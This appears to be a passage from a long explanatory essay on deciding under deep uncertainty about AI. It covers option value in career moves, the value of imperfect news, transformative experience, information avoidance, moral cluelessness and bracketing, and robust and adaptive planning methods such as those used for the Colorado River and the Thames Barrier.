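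Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the environmental economists' option value differs from Dixit and Pindyck's, although Fisher had argued that they are the same. Arrow and Fisher's version measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. At 60 percent in the career example, that is 4.2 − 1.0 = 3.2. Dixit and Pindyck's version measures how much better off a person is for being able to wait, compared with having to choose now or never, which is 4.2 − 2.8 = 1.4. Their version is the right one for deciding how much to give up for flexibility. A person at 60 percent could reasonably give up as much as 1.4, perhaps by turning down a promotion with a long notice period, to keep the move possible for another year. At 80 percent, a year of learning would still be worth 1.6 to someone who waited, but leaving now is worth more than waiting.

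People seem to grasp some of this without being taught. *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* reports a laboratory test in which participants chose a portfolio and later made an investment. They kept more flexibility in the first choice when they expected more information before the second, as Henry's theory predicts. The OECD also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents wanted a discount for committing at once instead of taking another year to learn, and the discount was more than three-quarters of the total they were willing to pay. The sample was small, and a survey about a lake is weak evidence of how people choose careers.

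In the same OECD chapter's study of Costa Rican forests, option value favoured more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values of the forest right. Similarly, a person weighing a career change should probably spend more effort on checking whether the loss is really 8 than on refining the value of delay.

### How good the news has to be

The value of information is how much learning something before choosing improves the result a person can expect. If the chance of fast advance is 40 percent, the best choice without news is to stay, which is worth 0. Perfect news a year from now would raise the expected result from 0 to 2.8, so the news is worth 2.8. The same news today would be worth 4, because the person could still get the full gain of 10.

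No real source on AI is perfect. Suppose the year's news is right 80 percent of the time, whichever way AI is going, and that the person leaves only if the news points to fast advance. There are two ways to end up leaving:

- AI is fast and the news is right, with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The person gains 7.
- AI is slow and the news is wrong, with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The person loses 8.

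Waiting is then worth 0.32 × 7 − 0.12 × 8 = 1.28, less than half of its value with perfect news. If the news is right only 60 percent of the time, both probabilities are 0.24, and acting on the news gives 0.24 × 7 − 0.24 × 8 = −0.24 on average. The person does better to ignore the news and stay, so waiting for it is worth nothing.

News from the 60 percent source is better than a coin toss but still worthless, because it cannot change the person's decision. After a year's delay, leaving is worthwhile only if the chance of fast advance is above 8/15, or about 53 percent. A report of fast advance from this source raises the person's estimate from 40 to only 50 percent, while the same report from the 80 percent source raises it to 73 percent. To be worth anything here, a source must be right more than about 63 percent of the time.

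Waiting is also less worthwhile when the news is less reliable. With perfect news, the person should wait at any chance up to 73 percent. That limit drops to about 59 percent with the 80 percent source and to about 45 percent with the 60 percent source, which is close to the limit from the plain sum. People who expect to be nearly as uncertain next year as they are today therefore gain little by waiting.

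Information that cannot change a choice has no decision value, however alarming it is, and most headlines about AI are of this kind. Suppose a saver raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 3 percent to 10 percent after reading Evan Hubinger's warning. Their plan would not change, because 10 percent is still far below the 83 percent at which stopping became the best plan in the savings table. A report on wages could be far more useful to the same saver, because a modest shift in the chance of a wage collapse can change the choice between normal and hard saving.

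Weak reports can add up. If two independent sources, each right 60 percent of the time, both point to fast advance, the estimate rises from 40 to 60 percent and leaving becomes worthwhile. Together the two sources are worth 0.24, though either alone is worth nothing. The sources do have to be independent, and a dozen articles about one resignation count as one report. The value of a report also depends on the reader's initial estimate. For someone who starts at 10 percent instead of 40, even the 80 percent source is worth nothing, because a report of fast advance would raise the estimate only to about 31 percent.

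### When waiting is the mistake

According to the OECD, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved, but it can help even people who start with no probabilities, if it lets them form some. Within a year, people may well learn whether AI is getting better at paid work. They are much less likely to learn whether they could control a superintelligence, since the decisive evidence may come only from building one.

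The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that an option's benefits often shrink gradually with delay, and that sometimes the option disappears altogether. In the career example, suppose the chance of fast advance is 60 percent, the news takes two years instead of one, and the gain drops by another 3 points to 4. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, less than the 2.8 from leaving now.

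Short AI timelines (estimates that AI will soon reach some high level of capability) make this problem worse. Fast progress would make the move worthwhile, but it may also end the opportunity before the news arrives, for instance because AI has taken over the entry-level jobs. If the chance of that, given fast progress, is more than one in three, the person at 60 percent should leave now. People with short timelines therefore have less time to learn and more to lose by waiting. This is a reason to act early, but only for people who already think the move is probably right. At 40 percent, leaving now still loses 0.8 on average, however soon the opportunity ends.

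Inaction can be irreversible too. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in a sense permanent. The OECD's example is climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, but neither can the climate if warming goes too far. Similarly, a person who might help prevent an AI catastrophe can keep their own options open by staying in their current job, but the world may lose options in the meantime.

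Many moves are also easier to undo than they look. Suppose the employer offers unpaid leave, so that leaving by mistake loses 2 instead of 8. If there is a 40 percent chance that leaving is right, leaving now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, the same as waiting a year for perfect information. If the loss is any smaller than 2, leaving now is better. Negotiating a way back can therefore be more useful than following forecasts for another year.

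Keeping options open means giving something up. A person who keeps savings in cash gives up returns, and one who rents in case a job moves gives up the security of owning. A nurse who retrains while keeping a licence current spends money and evenings on both. In the career example at 40 percent, the option is not worth keeping if it costs more than 2.8. Other losses are harder to quantify, because some things reward only people who have committed to them. An apprentice who is still considering another trade learns more slowly, and a partner may reasonably object to being one of several options.

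Delaying some choices is itself a decision. Fertility declines with age, so a couple who wait to have a child until the outlook for AI is clearer may no longer be able to have one. A degree is easier to postpone, but students tend to learn its value only after paying for it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a student who picks computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, but within a few years AI automates simple programming and increases competition for junior jobs. A gap year would not have revealed this, but taking broad courses before specialising might have.

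Saving differs from all of these because a person can save a little more or a little less. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result applies most cleanly to all-or-nothing choices. When the amount can vary, the prospect of better information does not always favour flexibility. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours flexibility in more cases than economists had thought, but not for people who strongly prefer a steady standard of living, so the theory does not support "wait and see" for every saver.

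### Choices that change the chooser

All these sums need a value for each outcome. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some of the biggest choices in life, nobody can supply one in advance. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but until she first sees something red, she can't know what seeing red is like or whether she will find it delightful or terrifying. Paul thinks a person who has never had a child is in the same position. Having a child is unlike any earlier experience, which makes it what Paul calls epistemically transformative. It may also be personally transformative, meaning that it replaces the person's core preferences with different ones.

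On Paul's view, therefore, people cannot rationally decide whether or not to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. Rules such as maximin do not help because, although they do not require probabilities, they still require a value for every possible outcome. Other people's reports do not help either. Paul borrows an example from David Lewis, who had never tasted Vegemite and held that no description could tell him what it was like. Paul's argument does not cover choices that people make on moral or other impersonal grounds.

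Many philosophers reject even the narrow claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out their replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that raising a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everybody enjoys looking into but nobody can describe. It would be rational to look, so a person can know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Richard Pettigrew proposes gathering evidence on how people's preferences change and giving weight to what one's past, present and future selves each want. Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's verdicts is no longer choosing by their own judgment, and that Pettigrew's method treats one's future self as a stranger. The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative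 Experience"* (2025), written a dozen years after the blogger's first reply to Paul, still maintains that people can make the decision rationally. Crockett (2026), in another encyclopedia entry titled *Transformative Experience*, counts the question among the field's current controversies.

The box example seems to show that people can still assign rough values to a choice, at least where most people who made it report being glad they did. But Paul does identify a limit on what waiting can achieve. A couple unsure about having a child because of AI may learn something from another year of news about the world the child would grow up in, but not about how they would feel as parents. They can find that out only by having a child, which they cannot reverse. Ji makes a related point about AI systems that give career advice. A forecast of employability may be useful, but it cannot settle what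 it would mean to become the person who lives that life, and a neat percentage can make the future look more certain than it is.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about big decisions before Paul did, recommended being reasonable where one cannot be fully rational. This means breaking a large step into smaller ones and keeping a way back for as long as possible, as couples do when they live together before marrying. For a career change, it could mean a secondment or an evening course. Such a trial reduces the loss from a mistake and gives the person some experience of the new work, which they cannot get by reading about AI while staying in their old job. Parenthood allows no such trial, although looking after a friend's baby for a weekend helps a little.

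### Curiosity, dread and duty

In standard economics, information is valuable only because it can lead to better decisions. On that view, free information can do no harm, except in special cases where ignorance gives a person a strategic advantage. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews a large body of evidence that people also care about information for its own sake.

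People sometimes want information that is useless for their decision. In one experiment, participants paid to find out which situation they were in, even though the same choice was best in all of them. Curiosity of this sort is a good reason to read about AI, which is among the more interesting things happening in the world. But it is the same kind of reason people have for following football, and nobody needs to feel negligent for lacking it.

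At other times people pay not to know. When researchers offered participants a test for two incurable forms of herpes, 5 percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the milder form, and 16 percent did so for the form most considered more serious. Investors also check their portfolios less often when the market is down. Golman and colleagues call avoidance active when people know the information exists and would turn it down even if it were free. Someone who leaves the room when AI comes up is probably avoiding information in this sense, but someone too busy to read about it is not.

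Economists explain why people avoid information by assuming that beliefs affect well-being directly. In a model by Botond Kőszegi, a patient who gets a bad diagnosis benefits from any treatment but immediately suffers from no longer believing they are healthy. The model predicts that people will avoid tests for grave conditions more than for mild ones, and will not avoid tests for conditions that doctors can cure completely. News about an AI catastrophe encourages avoidance on both counts, because the outcome is as grave as any and most readers can do little about it.

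Golman and colleagues treat such feelings as a legitimate part of a person's welfare, so it is reasonable to subtract dread from the value of information. If the worry from following AI closely for a year would reduce welfare by 1.5 points, the source that is right 80 percent of the time, valued at 1.28, is no longer worth having, but perfect news, valued at 2.8, still is. The actual size of that loss is a question for experiments on news consumption, and people are poor judges of it. According to the review, knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. People can also be most inclined to avoid information when they most need it. Women whose breast-cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or fading.

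Reading a lot does not prevent avoidance, because people can take in information without drawing the obvious conclusion from it. In a well-known experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one supporting each side. Both groups found fault with the study they disliked, and they ended up further apart. People who have rearranged their lives around the prospect of an AI catastrophe, or have publicly laughed at the idea, have similar motives to discount evidence against their view.

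Ignorance is occasionally useful in itself. The review suggests that investors who do not look at a falling market may avoid panic selling. Savers who know they might empty their pension account after an evening of bad AI news have good reason to read less of it. They can still get most of the news's value for their decisions by choosing a signpost, an observable event that would trigger a change of plan, and asking a calmer friend to watch for it.

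People may owe it to others to be informed. Golman and colleagues describe how ignorance can serve as an excuse, as when prosperous people avoid poor neighbourhoods where they might feel obliged to give. They also warn that voters who avoid uncomfortable information find it harder to reach common ground, and that news outlets then have less reason to report what their audience does not want to hear. One voter's reading will almost never change an election, so its decision value to that voter is close to zero. But governments will decide how to regulate AI, and they will do it badly if everyone skips the reading for that reason. Civic duty is therefore a reason to understand the main disputes about AI well enough to vote on them, which takes a few hours of careful reading before an election, not daily attention to the news.

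## Moral philosophy: acting for others when the long-run effects are unknown

A saver who picks the wrong pension plan bears most of the loss. Someone who funds AI safety research, or joins an AI company to change it from the inside, is trying to affect everyone, including people not yet born. Knowing the odds of a catastrophe would not settle such a choice, because it is also hard to know whether a given piece of work will help or backfire. A greater danger increases both the value of work that reduces it and the harm from work that accidentally worsens it.

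### Effects that cancel and effects that do not

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people can foresee almost none of the consequences of their actions. Lenman was criticizing consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make an act right or wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* lays out the argument. Many important acts affect who will later be born, and a great many trivial acts help to bring such acts about. Each new person has a lifetime of effects and perhaps descendants, so the foreseeable consequences are a tiny fraction of the total. Lenman concluded that if only consequences matter, we have little idea what to do.

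The philosopher Hilary Greaves illustrates the problem with the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, which delays or speeds up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which child they conceive.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts all this but denies that it should affect the decision. Helping might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on, and nothing makes one likelier than the other. Call two possible long-run results E and F, and let q be the chance that helping leads to E while walking on leads to F. If the reverse is equally likely, these results change the difference in expected value between helping and walking on by

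q × [v(E) − v(F)] + q × [v(F) − v(E)] = 0,

where v is the value of a result. The person can then decide on the basis of what is foreseeable, which is that an old lady gets across the road. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

Requiring the two acts' unforeseen effects to be exactly equal in expectation may be too strict. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) points out that someone who helps the old lady is a little more likely to befriend her, or to fall in love with her son. Friederich therefore requires only that we have no reason to expect either act's unforeseen effects to be much better overall. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) answers Lenman differently, arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better results, so people can follow those patterns without tracing each act's effects.

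Greaves thinks there is also a hard case, complex cluelessness, in which the unknown effects do not cancel. It arises between two actions, A and B, under three conditions:

- Some of what we know suggests that A's unforeseen effects will on the whole be much better than B's.
- Some of what we know suggests the opposite.
- It is unclear how much weight each set of reasons deserves.

Greaves's example is a charity that saves children from malaria. Saving lives may increase the population, which would affect far more people than the children saved. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the effects of changing the timing of a stranger's journey, these effects tend toward good or bad overall, but the donor can't tell which.

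### Four choices

The same test applies to actions that a person worried about AI might take. Each of the actions below could plausibly do good or harm.

| Choice | How it could help | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to AI safety work | Researchers learn to detect dangerous behaviour before a company releases a system | Better control makes powerful systems easier to sell, so companies build stronger ones sooner |
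| Joining a protest | Politicians see that voters care and pass safety laws | One country slows down, and less careful developers elsewhere take the lead |
| Taking a job at an AI company to make it safer | An insider persuades managers to delay a dangerous release | The employee's skill and good name help the company to compete, which speeds up the race |
| Giving to a local charity | A food bank feeds a family this week | The council sees that donors are paying and cuts its own support |

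All four choices also change who meets whom and which children are born, but by Greaves's argument we can ignore those effects. The effects listed in the table are harder to dismiss because people have specific reasons to believe in them. The job at an AI company fits all three of Greaves's conditions. Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed at Anthropic disagreed about it even though they all had inside knowledge of the company.

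Far fewer people protest about AI than worry about it, so one more marcher may add to a protest's influence. That would add to the protest's bad effects as well as its good ones. Warnings can also backfire. Early writing about the dangers of advanced AI may have helped inspire the founding of companies now racing to build it.

The local charity is the easiest of the four to judge. Its likely harms are about as large as its likely benefits, and a donor can investigate them by asking the food bank what happened to its council grant. But Greaves's malaria example shows that it still involves complex cluelessness, because a local charity that saves many lives also affects the size of the population.

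Greaves responded to complex cluelessness by recommending actions that aim at the long run from the start. Friederich argues that this does not help and can make matters worse. The argument relies on a distinction between causes that work in many circumstances, as a light switch does, and causes that work only if countless other details are just right, as when helping an old lady leads to a particular child's birth. Effects of the second kind can usually be ignored. Friederich thinks that donors can deal with the remaining worries about near-term aid, but that serious attempts to shape the distant future are inherently prone to backfire. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) repeats some of Friederich's examples. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a bioweapon, and publicity about catastrophic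 risks could give bad actors ideas.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have defended long-run giving. They doubt that any reasonable person could put the benefit of work on AI risk as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. Kollin and colleagues find this overconfident. They say we may know that extinction would be bad without knowing whether a particular gift makes it less likely. Friederich therefore seems right at least that a donor does not escape cluelessness by choosing a cause with higher stakes.

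### The argument from unawareness

Greaves's hard case arises when people can list the reasons on each side but cannot weigh them. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its title with Greaves's paper, goes further. Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies long-term risk, argues that many consequences have never occurred to us at all and that we picture others only vaguely. "AI takes over", for example, covers a vast number of futures that may differ greatly in value. DiGiovanni draws a sweeping conclusion about impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. The argument has three premises:

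1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It is not enough that the action fits a good rule of thumb.
2. If the person's picture of the consequences is too coarse, there is no reason to expect the ideal reasoner to rank either action higher, or to rank them equal. Any exact figure would be arbitrary, and so would a best guess without a figure.
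3. Everyone's picture of the total consequences is in fact that coarse, whichever two actions they compare.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. Lacking a justified preference is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two charities would choose whichever offered to match the first pound of the gift. On DiGiovanni's view, the matched pound would not justify preferring that charity, because it is tiny compared with the considerations that nobody can weigh.

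DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown effects cancel, as they do in Greaves's easy case, because not knowing their direction is no reason to treat good and bad as exactly balanced. When people discover a new consequence, they also learn something about what else they may have missed, which upsets any balance they had assumed. People have made many such discoveries, such as when many who thought faster technological progress looked good for humanity considered that it might also bring dangerous AI sooner.

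Other critics say that the options must be comparable because we have to choose between them. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose does not give us a reason for either choice. This seems correct, since a person can pick one of two roads at random without believing it is better.

The third premise is the most open to doubt, because it covers every pair of actions. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay written in reply, starts from an idealised choice about a button and a certain catastrophe, where the better action is clear. It then suggests adding real-world complications one at a time to see where the justification disappears. The justification may survive in some real choices. The philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and Andreas Mogensen think some actions are so obviously better for the world that we should reject any argument to the contrary. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can see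 the sum of all consequences directly, so a strong feeling about that sum is poor evidence. This answer is more persuasive when applied to a career in AI safety than to starting a nuclear war.

### Bracketing

People who reject the first premise can base a decision only on the consequences they can judge. Kollin and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, call this bracketing and explain it with a case from Mogensen. A donor can pay either for nets that protect a child from malaria or for a treat for a critically ill child. The outcomes, on an invented scale, are as follows.

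| Gift | Child at risk of malaria | Critically ill child | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Treat | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 30 percent if the donor pays for the treat. If the donor pays for nets, population growth might raise it to as much as 80 percent. The treat's expected total is then 1 − 30 + 35 = 6, while the nets' expected total lies anywhere from −60 to 15. Ordinary expected value with a range of probabilities therefore doesn't rank the two gifts. If the donor sets aside future people, because it is unclear which gift is better for them, the nets are better, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for the treat.

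The donor can decide whom to set aside in two ways. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each person separately, sets aside everyone for whom the better option is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, the donor looks for the largest groups for which one option is clearly better in total, and chooses that option if it is the same for all of these groups. Both methods favour nets, but in some other cases they favour different options.

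Suppose option A gives 1 unit of benefit to Ana and 10 to either Ben or Cleo. Option B gives Ana nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cleo would have missed out under A. Nobody has any idea which one that would be. The better option is clear for Ana but not for Ben or Cleo, so bottom-up bracketing counts only Ana and recommends A. But A always produces a total of 11 and B always produces 20, so B is clearly better for the three as a group, and top-down bracketing recommends it. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down method for this reason.

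Both methods can rank options in a circle. In the next case, what Ben receives depends on a coin of completely unknown bias.

| Option | Ana | Ben, if heads | Ben, if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether X or Y is better for Ben, so the choice depends on Ana's interests, and X beats Y. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z is better than X for Ben by at least 8 points however the coin lands, and that gain outweighs Ana's loss of 2. So X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X.

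Critics say that this lets other people exploit anyone who brackets. Suppose a person holds X and knows they will be offered a slightly worse version of X, then Y, then Z. They prefer Z to X, so they expect to accept Z if they still hold X at the last offer. They prefer Y to Z, so they would accept Y at the second offer. But they prefer even the worse version of X to Y, so they accept it at the first offer, although they could have kept X by refusing every offer.

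Kollin and colleagues reply that a person should first discard any plan that is clearly worse than another workable plan when everyone is counted, and only then apply bracketing. The first step removes both versions of X, because Z is clearly better than either. Bracketing then favors Y over Z. In this order, no series of offers can lead the person to accept something clearly worse than what they could have kept.

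A drawback of this reply is that the person takes Y even though bracketing on its own ranks the spoiled X above it. Kollin and colleagues are not sure they have found the best version of the rule, and suspect that it may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful information. They also accept that if someone chooses among X, Y and Z all at once, any of the three is permissible. Bracketing is therefore most helpful when there are only two options, or when its rankings do not form a circle.

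Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits, such as malaria nets. This conclusion is less decisive for AI, since a catastrophe within a decade would kill people who are alive now. A donor who is confident that a safety project makes those people safer can support it while setting the distant future aside. But if the donor cannot tell whether the project helps or backfires, they have to bracket its effects on living people too, and the case for giving to a food bank is then stronger.

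### The replies of August 2026

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, held an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It received 76 entries (Aldred 2026, *Results*). The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, one of DiGiovanni's co-authors on bracketing.

Elliott Thornley's winning essay argues that people who hold ranges of probabilities can still rule out some actions. Under standard assumptions, an action that is not best under any probability in the range loses to some random mixture of other actions. The coin bet that always paid 2.35 lost this way to a mixture worth 2.4. Thornley suggests choosing an action that is the single best under at least one probability in the range. One judge called this very thin support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one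 set of probabilities but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Thornley's rule could then permit both Coxon's resignation and the colleagues' decision to stay.

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, one of two essays Aldred lists in joint second place, objects to maximality because a single probability assignment can overturn a verdict that holds under all the others. Vinding would instead let one action be better than another to some degree. One possible measure is the distance between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges of expected value, divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths.

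For the malaria nets and the treat, the midpoints are −22.5 and 6 and the half-widths are 37.5 and 0. The score is (−22.5 − 6) ÷ 37.5 = −0.76, which strongly favours the treat. If the chance of resources running out after buying nets were instead between 10 and 40 percent, the nets would be worth between 0 and 45, and the score would be 0.73 in their favour. The graded measure strongly favours one option in each case, while maximality favours neither, but only someone who knows roughly where the range ends can use the graded measure. One of the judges made a similar objection, that the limits of our ranges are too vague even for statements about degree. Vinding's more modest practical advice is to support research that improves our estimates and to build up resources that people can later use in different ways, much as someone unsure about a career might keep their options open.

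The other second-placed essay, the pseudonymous *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), defends bottom-up bracketing by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people. In the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ana can object to B, but neither Ben nor Cleo can object to A, given what anyone knows. Starting from people also answers DiGiovanni's worry that donors could get whatever result they wanted by choosing how to divide up the consequences. The judges doubted that the method would guide real choices. A gift for malaria nets seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

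The most direct reply in the competition was that people should act on their best guess anyway. People eat sandwiches without a complete list of what could happen afterwards, and forecasters predict wars and elections better than chance without such a list. The distant future may just be a harder case of the same kind. On this view, a person who finds the reasons for one action somewhat stronger should choose it, even if they can't fully explain that judgment.

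DiGiovanni answers that a decision about the whole future depends on how one fills in the missing details, while the sandwich decision does not. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also showed that a good record in short-range forecasting does not establish whose guess about the long run to follow.

However, some choices about AI require guessing further ahead than others. Predicting whether a new test will catch dangerous behaviour in next year's models is much more like ordinary forecasting than like predicting the next million years. A donor can make a reasonable guess about next year's models and admit to having none about the distant future. The best-guess reply works well for a donor who cares about the nearer effects, but it is less convincing for one who gives because of the trillions of people who might one day live.

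The judges reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and withheld a prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an outstanding entry. This verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because all three judges had already written in support of taking cluelessness seriously.

### If the sceptical argument is right

DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns impartial reasons for acting. People also have other reasons, and DiGiovanni mentions rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion. An employee who has promised to report test results accurately should do so, and doesn't need to work out how the report will affect the next thousand years. A parent has a reason to comfort a frightened child even without a view about the distant future.

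Friederich describes an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill that cluelessness also threatens any morality with a strong duty not to cause harm. If almost everything we do eventually causes serious harm to somebody, such a duty seems to forbid almost everything. The obvious solution is to limit the duty to harms a person intends or could reasonably foresee. An engineer would then break the duty by hiding a known fault, but not by commuting in a way that changes which children are born.

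The argument also leaves self-interested reasons intact. The savings table measured only how well the saver's own life would go, so none of its results depended on total consequences. The argument does not show that distant people don't matter, either. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post that takes its title from Lenman's paper, points out that consequences can matter even if nobody can see them.

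If the sceptics are right, the case for the local gift weakens least of the four, because a donor can give out of concern for the family that eats this week. A protester can march because it is honest to say in public what one believes. Someone who thinks an AI company is reckless can refuse to take part without first showing that refusing lowers the odds of catastrophe. Someone who takes the job can do it for the salary or because the work is interesting. DiGiovanni also allows that people might keep working on AI risk because nobody has offered them anything better, but asks them to admit this to themselves so that they notice if something better comes along.

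Not knowing the long-run effects weakens the case for giving to AI safety work the most, since many donors give for the sake of people in general. A donor who gives to protect their own children instead has fewer consequences to consider, but still has to judge whether the project will make AI safer in the children's lifetime or bring the danger closer.

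## How planners build robust and adaptable plans

The decision rules that led to normal or hard saving all apply to a fixed list of options. Engineers and officials who plan reservoirs and flood defences also lack agreed probabilities, but they put much of their effort into improving the options. They look for conditions under which a plan would fail, amend the plan, and decide in advance what to watch for. A single household can use scaled-down versions of two of their methods, Robust Decision Making and dynamic adaptive policy pathways.

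### Robust Decision Making

When British ships sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, staff at the RAND Corporation who distrusted its computer models of combat challenged the modellers to predict the war. The voyage would take two months, and everyone knew which forces each side had. The modellers declined, saying that their models gave insight, not predictions. RAND researchers later built Robust Decision Making around a use for models that cannot predict. Analysts run a model thousands of times under different assumptions to learn when a plan would fail. They work in five steps:

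1. The people involved list their goals, the actions open to them and the uncertainties they cannot control, and propose a plan.
2. Analysts run the plan through many futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate failure from success.
4. They amend the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.
5. They compare what each version gives up, such as money for reliability.

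People who disagree about the odds can take part without settling that dispute, because they can all examine the same list of failures.

In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began a study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. Analysts combined possible river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for how the system would operate, producing 23,508 futures. They simulated the river month by month from 2012 to 2060. One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet. Existing management was likely to miss this goal if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record.

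The planners assembled four packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In the simulation, managers checked the levels of two reservoirs and the previous five years of flow each year, and started the next measure on their list when these fell too low. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmentally focused measures cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

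Carrying on as before led to the most regret in dry futures, and building everything led to the most in wet ones. The adaptive plans did tolerably in both, although some still led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Evan Bloom at RAND later found that if severe decline was about 30 percent likely, all the measures on the list would probably be insufficient, and the region would need something more drastic, such as water markets or new technology.

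Analysts often call a plan robust if its regret stays within some limit in the largest number of futures. In the savings table, hard saving has a regret of 1 or less in all four futures, normal saving in three, and stopping in two. But if the limit is half a point, normal saving meets it in three futures and hard saving in only one. If the limit is zero, stopping ranks first, because it is the best option in two futures. The count also changes when someone divides a future in two, as the equal-weight rule's averages did. Analysts therefore tend to use the count to show trade-offs, and leave the choice to the people it will affect.

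In the savings table, normal saving fails in a wage collapse, where it is worth 4 and hard saving is worth 7. Suppose the saver starts with normal saving, amends the plan by switching to hard saving when wages begin to fall, and loses nothing in the other futures. The amended plan's largest regret is smaller than hard saving's only if the amended plan is worth more than 6 in a wage collapse. The switch therefore has to recover more than two of the three lost points, which depends on the saver noticing the fall early.

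### Adaptive pathways

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways is a planning method that focuses mainly on timing. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) traces the Dutch version to a new generation of climate scenarios, which had forced the Netherlands to change regulations and update plans based on the old ones. Researchers wanted plans that would still work when the scenarios changed again, so they began by identifying the conditions under which each measure would stop working.

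One flood defence might cope with a metre of sea-level rise and another with two. Those limits don't depend on how fast the sea rises, so planners use scenarios only to estimate when it will reach them. They then work out which measures can follow which, and often draw the sequences as a metro map, with stations where they can switch between measures. Finally, they choose the first actions and the signposts for later ones. i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* (2017) describes this as a shift from planning in time to "planning conditional on observed developments".

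A signpost has to give planners enough time to prepare and carry out the next step. The most obvious measure is often a poor one. For example, a serious flood shows that a defence has failed, but it comes too late, and such floods are so rare that planners can learn little about the trend from one more or one fewer.

London's flood plan is an example of this. The Thames Barrier closes against high tides, and its operators need to keep closures to an average of no more than 50 a year so they can maintain it. As the sea rises, they must close it more often unless the walls upstream are high enough to let more tides through. The original 2012 plan called for raising those walls by 2065. According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), a ten-year review found the sea rising about as fast as expected, so the barrier could still last until 2070, but more frequent closures suggested that the walls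 should be raised sooner. The Environment Agency moved the deadline for the walls to 2050, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also moved the decision on what should replace or improve the barrier from 2050 to 2040, to allow time for planning and approval.

The Environment Agency has seven options for the Thames Barrier, four of which have very similar balances of cost and benefit. *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the agency will need land rights for all seven until it chooses, which is a drawback of keeping options open. The required wall heights will stay the same even if the deadlines move again. Officials check the state of the estuary every five years and revise the plan every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

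### Whether the methods improve results

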